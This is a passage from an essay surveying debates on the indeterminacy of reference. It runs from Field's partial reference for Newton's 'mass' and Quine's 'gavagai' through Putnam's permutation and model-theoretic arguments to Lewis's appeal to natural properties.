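Field later gave a simpler example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000). Before Newton, people used "heavier than" without distinguishing mass from weight, which is the force of gravity on a body. They almost always applied it to things at the Earth's surface, where whatever has more mass also weighs more. Did "heavier than" refer to having more mass or to having more weight?

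A 10-kilogram object on the Moon weighs about 16 newtons, while a 3-kilogram object on Earth weighs about 29 newtons, so the object on the Moon has more mass but less weight. Field concludes that no determinate fact settles whether the object on the Moon is "heavier than" the one on Earth, as pre-Newtonians used that expression.

Most comparisons have an answer, because a comparison is indeterminate only when the two relations disagree about the pair. If both objects are on Earth, the 10-kilogram one is heavier on either reading. A 20-kilogram object on the Moon has more mass and, at about 32 newtons, more weight than the 3-kilogram one on Earth, so it is also determinately heavier.

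Field rejects "neither" for the same reason as before. If the expression referred to nothing, then nobody before Newton said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, even an ox heavier than a sheep, which is hard to believe. He also sees no third relation that would be a better candidate.

This example supports indeterminacy better than "mass" in one respect. Mass and weight are both familiar, so we can judge the candidates without deciding how best to formulate relativity. But the example depends on a historical claim for which Field gives no detailed evidence. He grants that some pre-Newtonian remarks favour mass and others favour weight, and thinks the two groups were "probably about equally matched in importance", though a historian might find that they were not. Field doesn't say how unequal they would have to be for the expression to refer determinately to one relation,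 and his theory has no degrees of partial reference to describe a moderate imbalance.

According to Field, Newton in effect discovered that "heavier than" was indeterminate, and Einstein discovered that Newton's more careful replacement, "more massive than", was indeterminate too. A second particle, at rest with a rest mass of 1.1, has more rest mass than the particle moving at 0.6c (1.1 against 1) but less relativistic mass (1.1 against 1.25). So it is indeterminate which of them is more massive in Newton's sense.

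### "Gavagai" and the correlation of candidates

The 1974 paper applies partial reference to Quine's example. Quine had by then proposed that asking what a word refers to makes sense only relative to a translation of it. "Gavagai" would refer to rabbits relative to one translation manual and to rabbit stages relative to another. Field objects that this doesn't connect the word with rabbits unless our own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits and to nothing else, which Quine's indeterminacy thesis rules out. He also finds the proposal arbitrary, because Newton's "mass" would refer to rest mass relative to one translation and to relativistic mass relative to another, and Quine gives no reason to prefer either. On Field's theory nobody has to choose, because it is a fact about the word that it partially referred to both.

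But the truth rule gives absurd results if we apply it unchanged to the villagers' language. Suppose "gavagai" partially refers to rabbits and to rabbit stages. Suppose "sanu", which the rabbit manual translates as "are the same", partially refers to identity and to the relation of belonging to the same animal. If every combination is acceptable, there are four interpretations, one of which combines rabbit stages with identity. The linguist's conversation already excluded this combination, because it makes the villagers' "Evet" to "Sanu gavagai?" false when she points twice at one animal. Their answer would therefore not be true on every interpretation, so one of the most obvious truths in their language would have no truth value.

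Field prevents this by making the candidates of one word depend on those of another. He treats the word for identity as basic:

- If an interpretation assigns identity to "sanu", it must assign rabbits to "gavagai".
- If it assigns the relation of belonging to the same animal to "sanu", it must assign rabbit stages to "gavagai".

Only two interpretations remain, and the villagers' answer is true on both. The two interpretations correspond to Quine's two manuals, but Field doesn't ask the linguist to choose between them. One word may depend on a second, and the second on a third, but he requires the series to end with a word whose candidates don't depend on any other word.

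Miranda Vilchis objects that the word for identity is also open to Quine's arguments, and asks how we could tell that a word is basic. Field can answer part of this objection, because he lets a basic word be indeterminate and needs only that its candidates be independent of those of other words. But nothing in the villagers' behaviour makes "sanu" more basic than "gavagai". We could just as well begin with "gavagai", and interpret "sanu" as identity if "gavagai" stands for rabbits, or as the relation of belonging to the same animal if it stands for rabbit stages. The same two interpretations would be acceptable. The order seems to be a matter of convenience, and in the 2000 paper Field describes the candidates of two words as correlated without treating either word as basic.

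In 1973 Field insisted that partial reference consists of "perfectly objective relations" between words and things outside language. But if the order is dropped and candidates come in combinations, a list of what each word partially refers to doesn't show which combinations are acceptable. The physical facts that fix reference must then settle this too, which requires facts about how speakers use several words together. This is compatible with naturalism, but it requires more than Field did in 1972, when he hoped to explain the reference of each word separately.

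### The case for rest mass

In *Against Indeterminacy* (1977), John Earman and Arthur Fine argued that Newton's "mass" referred to rest mass after all. One argument for this view uses the modern formulation of relativity. In *Lecture 12* of a physics course at the University of Stuttgart, Lang writes momentum as *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/c²), where *m* is rest mass. At low speeds this is nearly equal to Newton's *mv*, so Lang concludes that we must identify *m* with Newton's mass.

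This reason isn't enough by itself. At low speeds, relativistic mass also approaches the value Newton would have assigned, so the limit doesn't favour either quantity.

A better argument is that we can keep both of Newton's principles by reinterpreting "velocity". Ordinary velocity is distance divided by the time measured by laboratory clocks. If we divide instead by the time on a clock that travels with the particle, which runs slow by a factor of 0.8, we get 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Rest mass times this velocity is 0.75, which is the correct momentum, and rest mass is the same in every frame. On this reading, the conjunction that Field counts as false is true.

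Field could reply that Newton didn't distinguish the two kinds of time either, just as he didn't distinguish the two kinds of mass. "Velocity" would then also be indeterminate, and its candidates would be paired with those of "mass", as the candidates for "sanu" and "gavagai" are. One acceptable interpretation would pair rest mass with velocity measured by the particle's clock, and another would pair relativistic mass with ordinary velocity. The momentum law would be true on both and therefore simply true, which improves on Field's own verdict. But the invariance claim would still be true on only one.

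To exclude the interpretation of Newton's "mass" as relativistic mass, one would have to argue that the better interpretation makes more of his principles true. Rest mass doesn't obviously do that, because Newton also held that the total mass of bodies stays the same in every interaction. If two particles, each of rest mass 1 and moving at 0.6c, collide head-on and stick together, their relativistic masses add up to 2.5 before the collision, and the combined body has a relativistic mass of 2.5 afterwards. Their rest masses add up to 2 before the collision, but the combined body, which is standing still, has a rest mass of 2.5. Relativistic mass is therefore conserved in the collision, and rest mass is not. One can count invariance as more important than conservation, but a naturalist then needs a reason to think that this ranking was already part of Newton's use of the word. Earman and Fine's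 position is better physics for today's purposes, but that doesn't show that Newton's word was determinate.

### Widely spaced referents and imprecise definitions

Norton gives a more general argument that reference survives changes of theory. He compares possible referents to numbers. Fractions lie so close together that a tiny error picks out a different one, while whole numbers are far enough apart that a small error doesn't matter. If a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5, the bag holds ten coins, because there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. Norton thinks scientific realists should expect the referents of theoretical terms to be widely spaced like this. Newton's theory and Einstein's assign almost exactly the same mass to the Moon, and he thinks this is enough for both to refer to the same property, even though mass can turn into energy only in Einstein's theory.

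Norton's argument is a good objection to Kuhn, whose view requires that Newton referred to an extra quantity close to Einstein's. It is less effective against Field, whom Norton doesn't discuss, because widely spaced candidates can still fit the evidence equally well. A bag of five-gram coins that weighs 52.5 grams is as close to eleven coins as to ten, and Newton's measurements fit rest mass and relativistic mass equally well.

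Norton loosely describes the common referent as the property that measures a body's resistance to acceleration, but this doesn't settle whether the referent is rest mass or relativistic mass. In relativity, that resistance depends on the direction of the force. For the particle at 0.6c, it is about 1.95 along the path and 1.25 across it. Petkov notes that Einstein defined a "longitudinal" and a "transverse" mass in 1905 and later avoided the concept of relativistic mass. Strictly, then, resistance to acceleration isn't rest mass, and it equals relativistic mass only for forces across the path.

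David Papineau's theory better explains how such ties arise. Papineau (1996) discusses terms that get their meaning from a scientific theory. Philosophers have long disagreed about which of the theory's assumptions define such a term. Papineau thinks that there is often no exact answer and that this is usually harmless, because the term has the same referent whichever assumptions are included. When it doesn't, scientists can make the definition more precise.

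Newton's "mass" seems to be one of the exceptions. The word refers to relativistic mass if its definition includes the momentum law but not the invariance claim, to rest mass if it includes the invariance claim but not the momentum law, and to nothing if it includes both. Physicists who now reserve "mass" for rest mass have made the definition more precise, as Papineau recommends, but this affects only later uses of the word. His theory therefore leaves Field's conclusion about Newton in place, but suggests that such cases are rarer than Field expected in 1973, when he thought many current scientific terms might well turn out to be indeterminate.

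### Kitcher's and Devitt's alternatives

Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that different uses of the same word can have different referents. His main example is the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. When Priestley described what it was like to breathe "dephlogisticated air", he was referring to oxygen, which he had produced. When he used the same words to mean air without its phlogiston, he referred to nothing, since phlogiston doesn't exist. Kitcher's proposal explains how Priestley could say true things in the vocabulary of a false theory, and it doesn't require partial reference, because each use has one referent or none.

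For "mass", this would mean that Newton referred to relativistic mass on some occasions and to rest mass on others, but it is hard to find anything that distinguishes the occasions. Some of Priestley's uses originated in a sample of gas and others in a theoretical description. A Newtonian who weighed a stone, however, was dealing with both quantities at once, and nothing about the occasion favours either as the referent.

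Kitcher's view also makes a Newtonian's errors awkward to explain if we use it to save Newton's principles one by one. Suppose "mass" refers to relativistic mass in the momentum law and to rest mass in the invariance claim, so that both are true. A Newtonian measures a particle's mass at rest as 1, infers from the invariance claim that its mass is still 1 at 0.6c, and infers from the momentum law that its momentum is 0.6. All his premises are true and his reasoning looks valid, but the momentum is actually 0.75. Kitcher would have to blame the mistake on a hidden change of referent mid-argument. Field's explanation is more natural. At least one premise is false on each interpretation, because Newton's theory was wrong. Kitcher's account works well for Priestley, but for "mass" it isn't a good replacement for partial reference.

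Michael Devitt accepts partial reference and tries to explain it causally. In his theory, a name gets its referent from "groundings", occasions on which speakers apply the name to something they are perceiving. If some groundings involve one thing and some involve another, the name partially refers to each. In the case of the two look-alike rabbits that a family called "Bella", about half the groundings involved one rabbit and half the other, so the name partially referred to both. Naturalists want this kind of explanation because it describes the basis of partial reference without using semantic terms. Field also hoped that causal relations would provide this basis.

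"Mass" is harder to explain in this way. Each grounding of "Bella" involved only one of the rabbits, but every weighing and every collision that grounded "mass" involved a body that had both quantities, so each grounding was connected with both. The same is true of "gavagai" and its candidates. If a causal connection with each candidate is enough for partial reference, "mass" partially refers to both quantities, as Field says, but "rabbit" also partially refers to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts and to rabbit stages. To avoid this, Devitt could require more than a causal connection, but he would then have to show that the extra condition excludes rabbit parts without also choosing between Newton's two masses.

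## Permutation arguments, 1968 to 1981

Evans and Fodor tested Quine's alternative readings of "gavagai" on one construction after another, and Quine's defenders had to repair the readings case by case. From 1968 on, Quine avoided such repairs by reassigning the referents of all the words in a language at once, so that every sentence keeps its truth value. A short proof guarantees this result. Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam used the same method in the 1970s. The proof applies to any language with the usual logical structure, including English.

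### A world of three objects

Imagine a world that contains only a cat, a mat and a cherry, with the cat on the mat. A small language for this world has three names, "the cat", "the mat" and "the cherry", and two predicates, "is furry" and "is on". (Treating "the cat" as a name keeps the example short.)

Each object now gets a replacement. The cherry replaces the cat, the cat replaces the mat, and the mat replaces the cherry. This is a permutation, because no two objects have the same replacement and every object replaces something. Under a new interpretation, each word stands for the replacements of whatever it stood for before.

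| Word | Standard interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "the mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "the cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "is furry" | the cat | the cherry |
| "is on" | the cat paired with the mat | the cherry paired with the cat |

On the reshuffled interpretation, "the cat" refers to the cherry, "the mat" refers to the cat, and "is on" applies only to the cherry and the cat, in that order. So "The cat is on the mat" is still true, and "The mat is on the cat" is still false. "Something furry is on the mat" is true on both interpretations.

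The words "is on" now stand for a different relation, which one thing has to another when the object the first replaced is on the object the second replaced. None of the objects has moved, and the cherry isn't lying on the cat. The method works only because the referents of all the words change together. If we had changed what "cat" and "mat" refer to but not what "is on" stands for, "The cat is on the mat" would have become false.

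Three objects have six permutations, one of which changes nothing, so the standard interpretation of this language has five rivals. With ten named objects, it would have 3,628,799 rivals.

### Why every sentence keeps its truth value

Let *I* be any interpretation, and let *f* be a function that takes each object to its replacement, where different objects have different replacements and every object is the replacement of something. The new interpretation, *I\**, follows two rules:

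- If a name refers to an object *d* on *I*, it refers to *f*(*d*) on *I\**.
- A predicate applies to *f*(*d*) on *I\** if and only if it applies to *d* on *I*. The same rule covers predicates and function symbols that relate several objects.

Tarski's rules define truth relative to a sequence *s* of objects, which supplies temporary referents for the variables. Let *f*(*s*) be the sequence we get by exchanging each member of *s* for its replacement. We must prove that a sentence is true on *I* relative to *s* if and only if it is true on *I\** relative to *f*(*s*). The proof starts with the simplest sentences and then covers each way of building longer ones.

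- **Names and variables.** If a name or variable refers to *d* on *I* relative to *s*, it refers to *f*(*d*) on *I\** relative to *f*(*s*). This also holds for longer expressions such as "the mother of Bella", by the rule for function symbols.
- **Simple sentences.** "*t* is furry" is true on *I* if and only if "is furry" applies to the referent of *t*. By the second rule above, this is so if and only if "is furry" applies on *I\** to the replacement of that referent, to which *t* now refers.
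- **"Not" and "and".** If A and B each have the same truth value on both interpretations, so do "not A" and "A and B", because their truth values depend only on those of A and B.
- **"Every".** "For every xₖ, A" is true on *I* relative to *s* if and only if A is true relative to every sequence that differs from *s* in the *k*-th place at most. Replacing the members of these sequences gives exactly the sequences that differ from *f*(*s*) in the *k*-th place at most, because every object is the replacement of something. A is therefore true relative to all the old sequences on *I* if and only if it is true relative to all the new ones on *I\**.

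A complete sentence has the same truth value on every sequence, so it has the same truth value on *I* and *I\**. "Or", "if" and "some" need no further steps, since we can define them using "not", "and" and "every".

The proof would fail if two objects could share a replacement. Suppose the cherry replaced both the cat and the mat. "Is furry" would then have to apply to the cherry because the cat is furry, and fail to apply to it because the mat isn't. "The cat is the mat" would also become true. But the replacements can come from any other collection of the same size as the original.

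### Proxies and shadows

Quine calls the replacement of an object its proxy, and he calls *f* a proxy function. In one of his examples, the proxy of each physical thing is its "cosmic complement", the rest of the physical universe. Different things have different complements, so the function is one-to-one. "Bella" then refers to the universe minus Bella, and "is a rabbit" applies to the complements of rabbits.

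In *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (2005), Christian Nimtz explains why proxy functions served Quine better than rabbit parts had. One rabbit has many undetached parts, so no one-to-one function pairs rabbits with them, and the linguist had to retranslate "same" and the number words. A rabbit has only one cosmic complement, the universe minus that rabbit, so two rabbits have exactly two complements and those words need no retranslation. The objections of Evans and Fodor therefore don't affect proxy functions. For instance, when "rabbit" is reinterpreted using cosmic complements, a brown rabbit with a white foot doesn't make "There is a white rabbit" true, because the universe minus the foot is not the universe minus the rabbit.

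In "The Inscrutability of Reference" (1979), Davidson supposes that every object has exactly one shadow. We can then let each name refer to the shadow of its usual bearer, and each predicate apply to the shadows of the things it usually applies to. On this interpretation, "Bella is a rabbit" is true if and only if Bella's shadow is the shadow of a rabbit, which is the case exactly when Bella is a rabbit.

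### The same truth value in every possible situation

The proof so far concerns only the truth values that sentences actually have. Nimtz points out that an interpretation must get more than these right. Speakers assent to "It's raining" on some occasions and not on others, so an adequate interpretation must give each sentence its truth conditions, meaning its truth value in every possible situation. The reshuffled interpretation of the cat and the mat doesn't yet do this. If "is on" simply stands for the cherry paired with the cat, "The cat is on the mat" will still be true after the cat has walked away.

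The solution is to apply the permutation separately in every possible situation. In each one, "is on" applies to two replacements exactly when the first original object is on the second in that situation. Once the cat has left the mat, "is on" no longer applies to the cherry that replaces the cat and the object that replaces the mat. The proof works within each situation, so every sentence keeps its truth value in all of them.

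In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam shows with a single sentence how far a referent can change under this stricter requirement. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe his example, which uses two invented predicates, "cat\*" and "mat\*". What they apply to depends on the situation:

| Situation | Cats\* are | Mats\* are | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
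|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | True | True |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | True | True |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | False | False |

In the last row, any two kinds of thing would work, as long as nothing of one kind is ever on anything of the other. The actual world belongs in the top row, so cats\* are in fact cherries. If we interpret "cat" as standing for cats\* and "mat" as standing for mats\*, then "cat" applies to cherries, but "A cat is on a mat" is still true in exactly the situations where it should be.

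These two definitions work for only one sentence. "Some cat is furry" would be false if "furry" kept its usual referent, because cherries aren't furry. Putnam therefore adds a general proof, in which he reinterprets the rest of the vocabulary to match.

### What else the argument needs

The proof shows that if one interpretation gives every sentence the right truth conditions, so do many others that assign different referents to the words. Fixing the truth conditions of whole sentences therefore doesn't fix what the words in them refer to.

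The linguist George Lakoff wanted to exclude such cases by requiring, in general, that changing the meanings of a sentence's parts change the meaning of the whole. Abbott and Hauser object that ordinary paraphrases violate this requirement. "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" are true in the same situations, although "taller" and "shorter" stand for different relations. But other English sentences show the difference between "taller" and "shorter", whereas no sentence reveals the change after a permutation.

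The conclusion that nothing fixes the referents of words requires a further premise, that reference depends only on the truth conditions of whole sentences. Quine and Davidson reach that premise in two steps. They hold that only speakers' verbal behaviour determines what words mean, and they assume that two interpretations fit this behaviour equally well if they agree on the truth conditions of every sentence. A naturalist can reject either step.

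Davidson accepts the conclusion and considers it harmless. In "Reality Without Reference" (1977), he argues that we test a theory of truth for a language by comparing its consequences for whole sentences with the circumstances in which speakers hold those sentences true. Reference is internal to the theory, and any assignment of referents that yields the right truth conditions works equally well. Davidson compares choosing between such assignments to choosing between temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct than the other.

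If the only purpose of reference is to yield truth conditions, the comparison is a good one. But Field also wanted reference to explain why sentences are true. Davidson reverses the order of explanation and starts from sentences. He has some reason to, since evidence about speakers mostly concerns whole sentences, but he then has to explain what gives a sentence its truth conditions without relying on its words.

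His view also has an unwelcome consequence that has no parallel in the case of temperature. Nimtz observes that someone who says "Gene Kelly was the greatest dancer ever" would be talking about Mount Everest just as much as about Kelly. If our thoughts have the same content as our sentences, she would also be thinking about Everest just as much as about Kelly.

### Does behaviour restrict the proxies?

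Nimtz argues that Quine and Davidson should reject the indeterminacy on their own principles. He grants that behaviour alone determines meaning, but thinks that behaviour rules out almost every proxy function:

- A speaker stops asserting "It's raining" when the rain stops, but no change in her surroundings makes her stop asserting "Tigers are carnivores". Her assertions about the rain therefore depend on the situation she is in. Nimtz infers that an object and its proxy must always appear in the same situations, which excludes numbers and cosmic complements.
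- A hiker who shouts "A tiger!" is reacting to the region that the tiger occupies, and if it comes up behind him he says nothing. The proxy of a tiger must therefore be in the same place as the tiger, which excludes its shadow.
- A function could take one tiger to its left whisker and another to the tip of its nose. But people learn "tiger" by generalising from similar cases, and nothing in their behaviour varies in a way that would match such a mixture. The proxies of tigers must therefore all be of one kind.
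- Quine and Davidson both think that causes help to determine meaning, so the proxy of something that can be a cause must itself be able to be a cause. Nimtz thinks this excludes a tiger's centre of gravity.

He can think of few proxies that pass all these tests. "Tiger" might refer to tigers, their surfaces or their textures, which would be ordinary indeterminacy at worst.

Quine answers, in a passage that Nimtz quotes, that the same visual patches still prompt the same observation sentences after the reinterpretation. The hiker shouts "A tiger!" on the same occasions whether "tiger" stands for tigers or for their cosmic complements, because the sentence has the same truth conditions either way. It is a fact about his behaviour that the region in front of him prompts the shout, but the claim that his word must refer to something in that region is a principle about how reference depends on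 behaviour. Quine rejected a principle of the same sort, Evans's view that a predicate should apply to things whose boundaries matter to speakers.

The criticism is more effective against Davidson, who wrote that in the simplest cases words refer to what causes them. Shadows and cosmic complements don't cause anyone to shout "A tiger!", so Davidson seems to have accepted a principle that excludes them. But the tests apply only to words for things that speakers can observe. A function that reshuffles the numbers and maps every physical object to itself passes them all, so they don't show what "seven" refers to.

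### Putnam's ideal theory

Putnam used the argument against what he called metaphysical realism, the view that the world is independent of our descriptions of it, so that even a theory that met every standard scientists could apply might be false. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) asks us to imagine such an ideal theory. It is consistent and simple, predicts every observation correctly, and implies that there are infinitely many things, which he assumes is true.

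A model of a theory is a collection of objects together with an interpretation on which the theory is true of them. By a standard result in logic, a consistent theory of this kind has models of every infinite size. We can choose a model with as many objects as the world has pieces, pair them one-to-one, and let each word stand for the pieces paired with its referents in the model. The theory is then true of the world under this interpretation. If a correct interpretation only has to make the ideal theory true and agree with observation, this one is correct, and the ideal theory can't be false.

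Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) relies more heavily on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. A collection is countable if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. The theorem concerns theories whose quantifiers, "every" and "some", range only over objects and not over their properties. If such a theory has an uncountable model, it also has a countable one. In the stronger version that Putnam uses, we can get the countable model by discarding objects from the original, and each predicate still applies to the same remaining objects as before.

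The theorem implies that the axioms of set theory have a countable model if they have any model, even though the axioms prove that the real numbers are uncountable. Thoralf Skolem explained in 1922 why this isn't a contradiction. A numbered list of all the model's "real numbers" exists, but the list isn't an object in the model. The sentence "The real numbers are uncountable" is true in the model because there it means only that the model contains no such list. The axioms therefore don't guarantee that "uncountable" has its intended meaning.

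More observations wouldn't fix what our words refer to. Putnam supposes that we could measure countably many physical quantities, as precisely as we like, at every point in space and time with rational coordinates. These measurements would yield only countably many results, so a countable model can agree with all of them.

The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem provides interpretations with different numbers of objects, which a permutation cannot do. A related theorem of Putnam's also allows truth values to differ. It concerns the hypothesis that every set is constructible, meaning definable by a certain step-by-step procedure. Kurt Gödel showed that set theorists can consistently add this hypothesis to their axioms, but he came to believe that it is false. Putnam proves that for any countable collection of real numbers, the axioms together with the hypothesis have a model that contains them all. Since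 real numbers can encode every measurement that anyone could make, some interpretation fits all the measurements and also makes the hypothesis true. If only axioms and measurements fix the interpretation, and the axioms don't settle the hypothesis, then the hypothesis has no determinate truth value.

The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem matters for set theory, but not much for ordinary words such as "cat". David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, notes that the argument about ordinary words needs only a copy of a model, with the same structure and different objects, and that such a copy exists whenever the world contains enough things. The theorem adds only that any infinite number of things is enough. It also requires "every" and "not" to have their usual meanings already, which Lewis thinks Putnam has no right to assume if the reference of all other words is in doubt.

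### Van Fraassen on speaking one's own language

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), Bas van Fraassen says the argument is disturbing only if we treat our own language as a foreign one. Anthropologists with only recordings of an unknown language might well find many interpretations that fit, and nobody would be surprised. In our own case, he argues, we can't specify an interpretation that assigns things to words unless we can describe those things. But if we can describe them, we can also say which interpretations are wrong, since any that doesn't assign cats to "cat" is wrong.

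He calls "'Cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. An English speaker can't coherently deny it, but it isn't a necessary truth, since "cat" could have come to denote rats. He concludes that for a theory in our own language, being true isn't the same as being true on some interpretation. Suppose a theory implies that infinitely many things are water. If the world contains infinitely many things, some interpretation makes the theory true. But if every sample of water consists of molecules and there are only finitely many molecules, the theory is false, because "water" denotes water.

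This is a good answer to Putnam's claim that an ideal theory can't be false. But van Fraassen also concludes that how reference is fixed is a pseudo-problem, and this doesn't follow. He suggests that "I exist" may be another pragmatic tautology. Nobody can coherently deny her own existence, but a biologist can explain how she came to exist. A naturalist can likewise take for granted that "cat" denotes cats and still ask which facts made it denote cats rather than rats.

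### Is a causal theory "just more theory"?

Many philosophers would say that causation connects "cat" with cats. When people learn and use the word, cats affect them in a way that cherries don't. Putnam replied in 1977 that a causal theory of reference consists of further sentences, and that we can reinterpret the word "causes" as easily as "cat". In 1980 he described adding a causal theory to the rest of science as just adding more theory.

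Suppose there are as many cats as cherries, and a permutation swaps each cat with a cherry and leaves everything else, including utterances, unchanged. Suppose we also add the sentence "Cats cause utterances of 'cat'" to our theory. On the reshuffled interpretation, "cats" applies to cherries, and "cause" applies to a cherry and an utterance whenever the cat swapped with that cherry caused the utterance. The new sentence comes out true, so adding it doesn't rule out this interpretation.

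Michael Devitt made the main objection to this reply in 1983, and Lewis agreed with him a year later. A causal theorist requires that the things an interpretation assigns to "cat" actually cause uses of the word in the appropriate way, not merely that sentences about causation come out true. Cherries don't cause uses of "cat" in that way, so the reshuffled interpretation is wrong, whatever sentences it makes true. Similarly, a key opens a lock because of its shape. Reinterpreting the word "shape" so that this explanation came out true of a different key wouldn't make that key open the lock.

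Putnam accused the causal theorists of begging the question. Lewis thinks they can't win the dispute under Putnam's rules, because whenever they explain how a word refers, Putnam can ask how the words in that explanation refer. But their account might still be correct, and its own words might refer because of the relation it describes.

According to Lewis, Putnam's reply assumes that we alone decide how our words refer. If that were so, a causal constraint would apply only because we had said or thought that it should, and whatever we say or think can be reinterpreted. But the naturalist denies this assumption, since she holds that facts about the world fix reference whether or not anyone has described them. Putnam's reply would also undermine his own requirement that an interpretation agree with observation, because "agrees with observation" can be reinterpreted just as "causes" can. His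 reply therefore gives no good reason to reject a causal constraint.

Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, discusses two more objections from Putnam's later work. One is that a cat's being on a mat and a cat\*'s being on a mat\* are the same event, so whatever one causes, the other causes too. Devitt finds this hard to accept. But even if it were true, it wouldn't follow that cats and cats\* have the same effects, and they don't, since cats\* are actually cherries.

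Putnam's other objection is that nothing in nature distinguishes the cause of an event from background conditions, and that we draw this line to suit our interests. Devitt thinks there must still be some basis in nature for saying that "cat" has a causal link to cats that it doesn't have to dogs, but he admits he has nothing interesting to say in support of this. He does point out that the objection would count equally against every causal notion in psychology, economics and history.

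Devitt no longer thinks the causal reply is complete, because "cat" stands in some causal relation to almost everything. One could define a rival relation, reference\*, by an odd causal route that leads from "cat" to dogs. Devitt answers that reference matters more than reference\* because it explains what people do. A woman sees Devitt's cat Nana, thinks "I love that cat", and strokes Nana. The fact that her thought is about cats helps explain why she had it and why she stroked Nana, whereas the fact that "cat" refers\* to dogs explains neither.

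This is a good reason to prefer cats to dogs or cherries, but it doesn't rule out closer candidates, such as the cat's surface. The surface is present whenever the cat is, and the woman touches it when she strokes the cat. According to Nimtz, causation can exclude surfaces only if a thing and its surface count as different causes, and Quine and Davidson both distinguish causes too coarsely to separate the two. Devitt also doubts that historical causal theories can by themselves explain why a name refers to a cat and not to a spatial or temporal part of one. Lewis thinks that causal links don't always settle what a word refers to, and he looks for the missing constraint in the candidate referents themselves, some of which he regards as more natural than others.

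## Lewis's appeal to natural properties, 1983 to 2026

Devitt relies on causes to explain why "cat" doesn't refer to cherries, whereas David Lewis looked at the things a word might refer to. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), and a year later in his reply to Putnam, he proposed that some properties make better referents than others because they mark real similarities in nature. He took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists without being one himself.

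### From one name to a whole language

Lewis begins with a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" by saying that its bearer did several things. The name refers to whoever did those things or, if nobody did all of them, to whoever comes closest. A detective who suspects a couple can introduce two names together, "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher", by describing what each did and how they were related.

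This account of how a new name gets its referent works only if "murdered" and the rest of the detective's vocabulary already have theirs. One could instead treat every word in the language as the detective treats his two names, so that no word needs a referent before the others have theirs. On this view, which Lewis calls global descriptivism, the right interpretation of a language is whichever makes true everything its speakers accept, or as much of it as possible.

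Global descriptivism makes it almost impossible to be wrong. Suppose the detective believes that one man committed all five murders, when five different people did. Some interpretation of "man", "murder" and his other words still makes his theory true, because any consistent theory is true on countless interpretations if the world contains enough things. Global descriptivism counts every such interpretation as correct, so it makes reference radically indeterminate and counts the detective's mistaken theory as true. Lewis concludes that something besides the truth of accepted sentences must help to fix reference.

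Lewis thinks a causal constraint could in principle fix what a word stands for, but that causal theories sometimes choose the wrong referent. He prefers to put causal facts into the descriptions, so that "beech" refers to the trees that cause our uses of "beech" in a certain way. Such descriptions just add to the sentences an interpretation must make true, so he still needs another kind of constraint.

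### How naturalness works

Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis ranks four classes from most to least natural: silver things, metal things, green things and "grue" things, a class Nelson Goodman invented. All four rank far above the countless classes whose members have nothing in common. A low rank doesn't make reference impossible. Lewis illustrates this by referring to an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

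For Lewis, the right interpretation of a language is the one that best balances making accepted sentences true with giving words natural referents. As a physicalist, he takes the most natural properties to be the fundamental ones of physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these must be. People could have words for cats long before they had any for the properties of quarks, because the balance concerns the language as a whole. Interpreting "cat" as standing for electric charge would give the word a very natural referent but make nearly everything people say about cats false.

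Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, suggests measuring this by counting the logical connectives in the shortest definition of each referent, then adding up the counts for all the words. A lower total is better. "Has positive charge and a mass of one kilogram" scores 1, for the "and".

To compare green with grue, let us pretend that "green", "blue", "emerald", "sapphire" and "examined before 2030" need no definition, and that all emeralds are green and all sapphires are blue. A thing is grue if and only if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. This definition has four connectives. Suppose speakers have examined 100 green things and called them "green", and accept "All emeralds are green". Some emeralds will stay in the ground until after 2030.

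| "Green" stands for | "Emerald" stands for | Fit: accepted sentences that are true | Naturalness: connectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green things | Emeralds | 101 of 101 | 0 |
| Grue things | Emeralds | 100 of 101 | 4 |
| Grue things | Emeralds examined before 2030, and sapphires not examined before 2030 | 101 of 101 | 8 |

The interpretation in the middle row fits every past application of "green" to a particular thing. It fails only for "All emeralds are green", because the emeralds still in the ground are green and so not grue. The last interpretation removes this failure by changing what "emerald" stands for, so it fits as well as the first, and only naturalness distinguishes the two.

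But the number of connectives a definition needs depends on which words we leave undefined. Call a thing "bleen" if it is blue and examined before 2030, or green and not examined before 2030. If we leave "grue" and "bleen" undefined, defining "green" takes four connectives: a green thing is grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined before 2030. Lewis must therefore hold that nature, not our vocabulary, determines which words we start from.

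Fit can outweigh naturalness. Goodman's readers use "grue" for grue things, and interpreting it as "green" would save four connectives but make much of what they say false. In other cases naturalness matters more. Before Einstein, people believed that if two events are simultaneous for one observer, they are simultaneous for all. Williams observes that we describe this as a false belief about simultaneity. The belief was probably true of some contrived relation, and if only fit mattered, people would have been talking about that relation.

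### Near ties

Lewis doesn't expect this method to give every word a single referent. He says the trade-off between fit and naturalness is vague, so some words will be moderately indeterminate. One of his examples is Newton's "mass", which has two imperfect candidates, neither much better than the other.

Relativistic mass obeys the momentum law and is conserved in collisions, while rest mass is the same in every frame. If the three principles count equally, relativistic mass fits better, since it satisfies two of them and rest mass satisfies one. Rest mass is arguably more natural, since a particle's relativistic mass depends on its speed in a given frame as well as on its rest mass. Which one "mass" refers to depends on whether satisfying one more principle outweighs needing a longer definition, and no fact settles this if the relative weights of fit and naturalness are vague.

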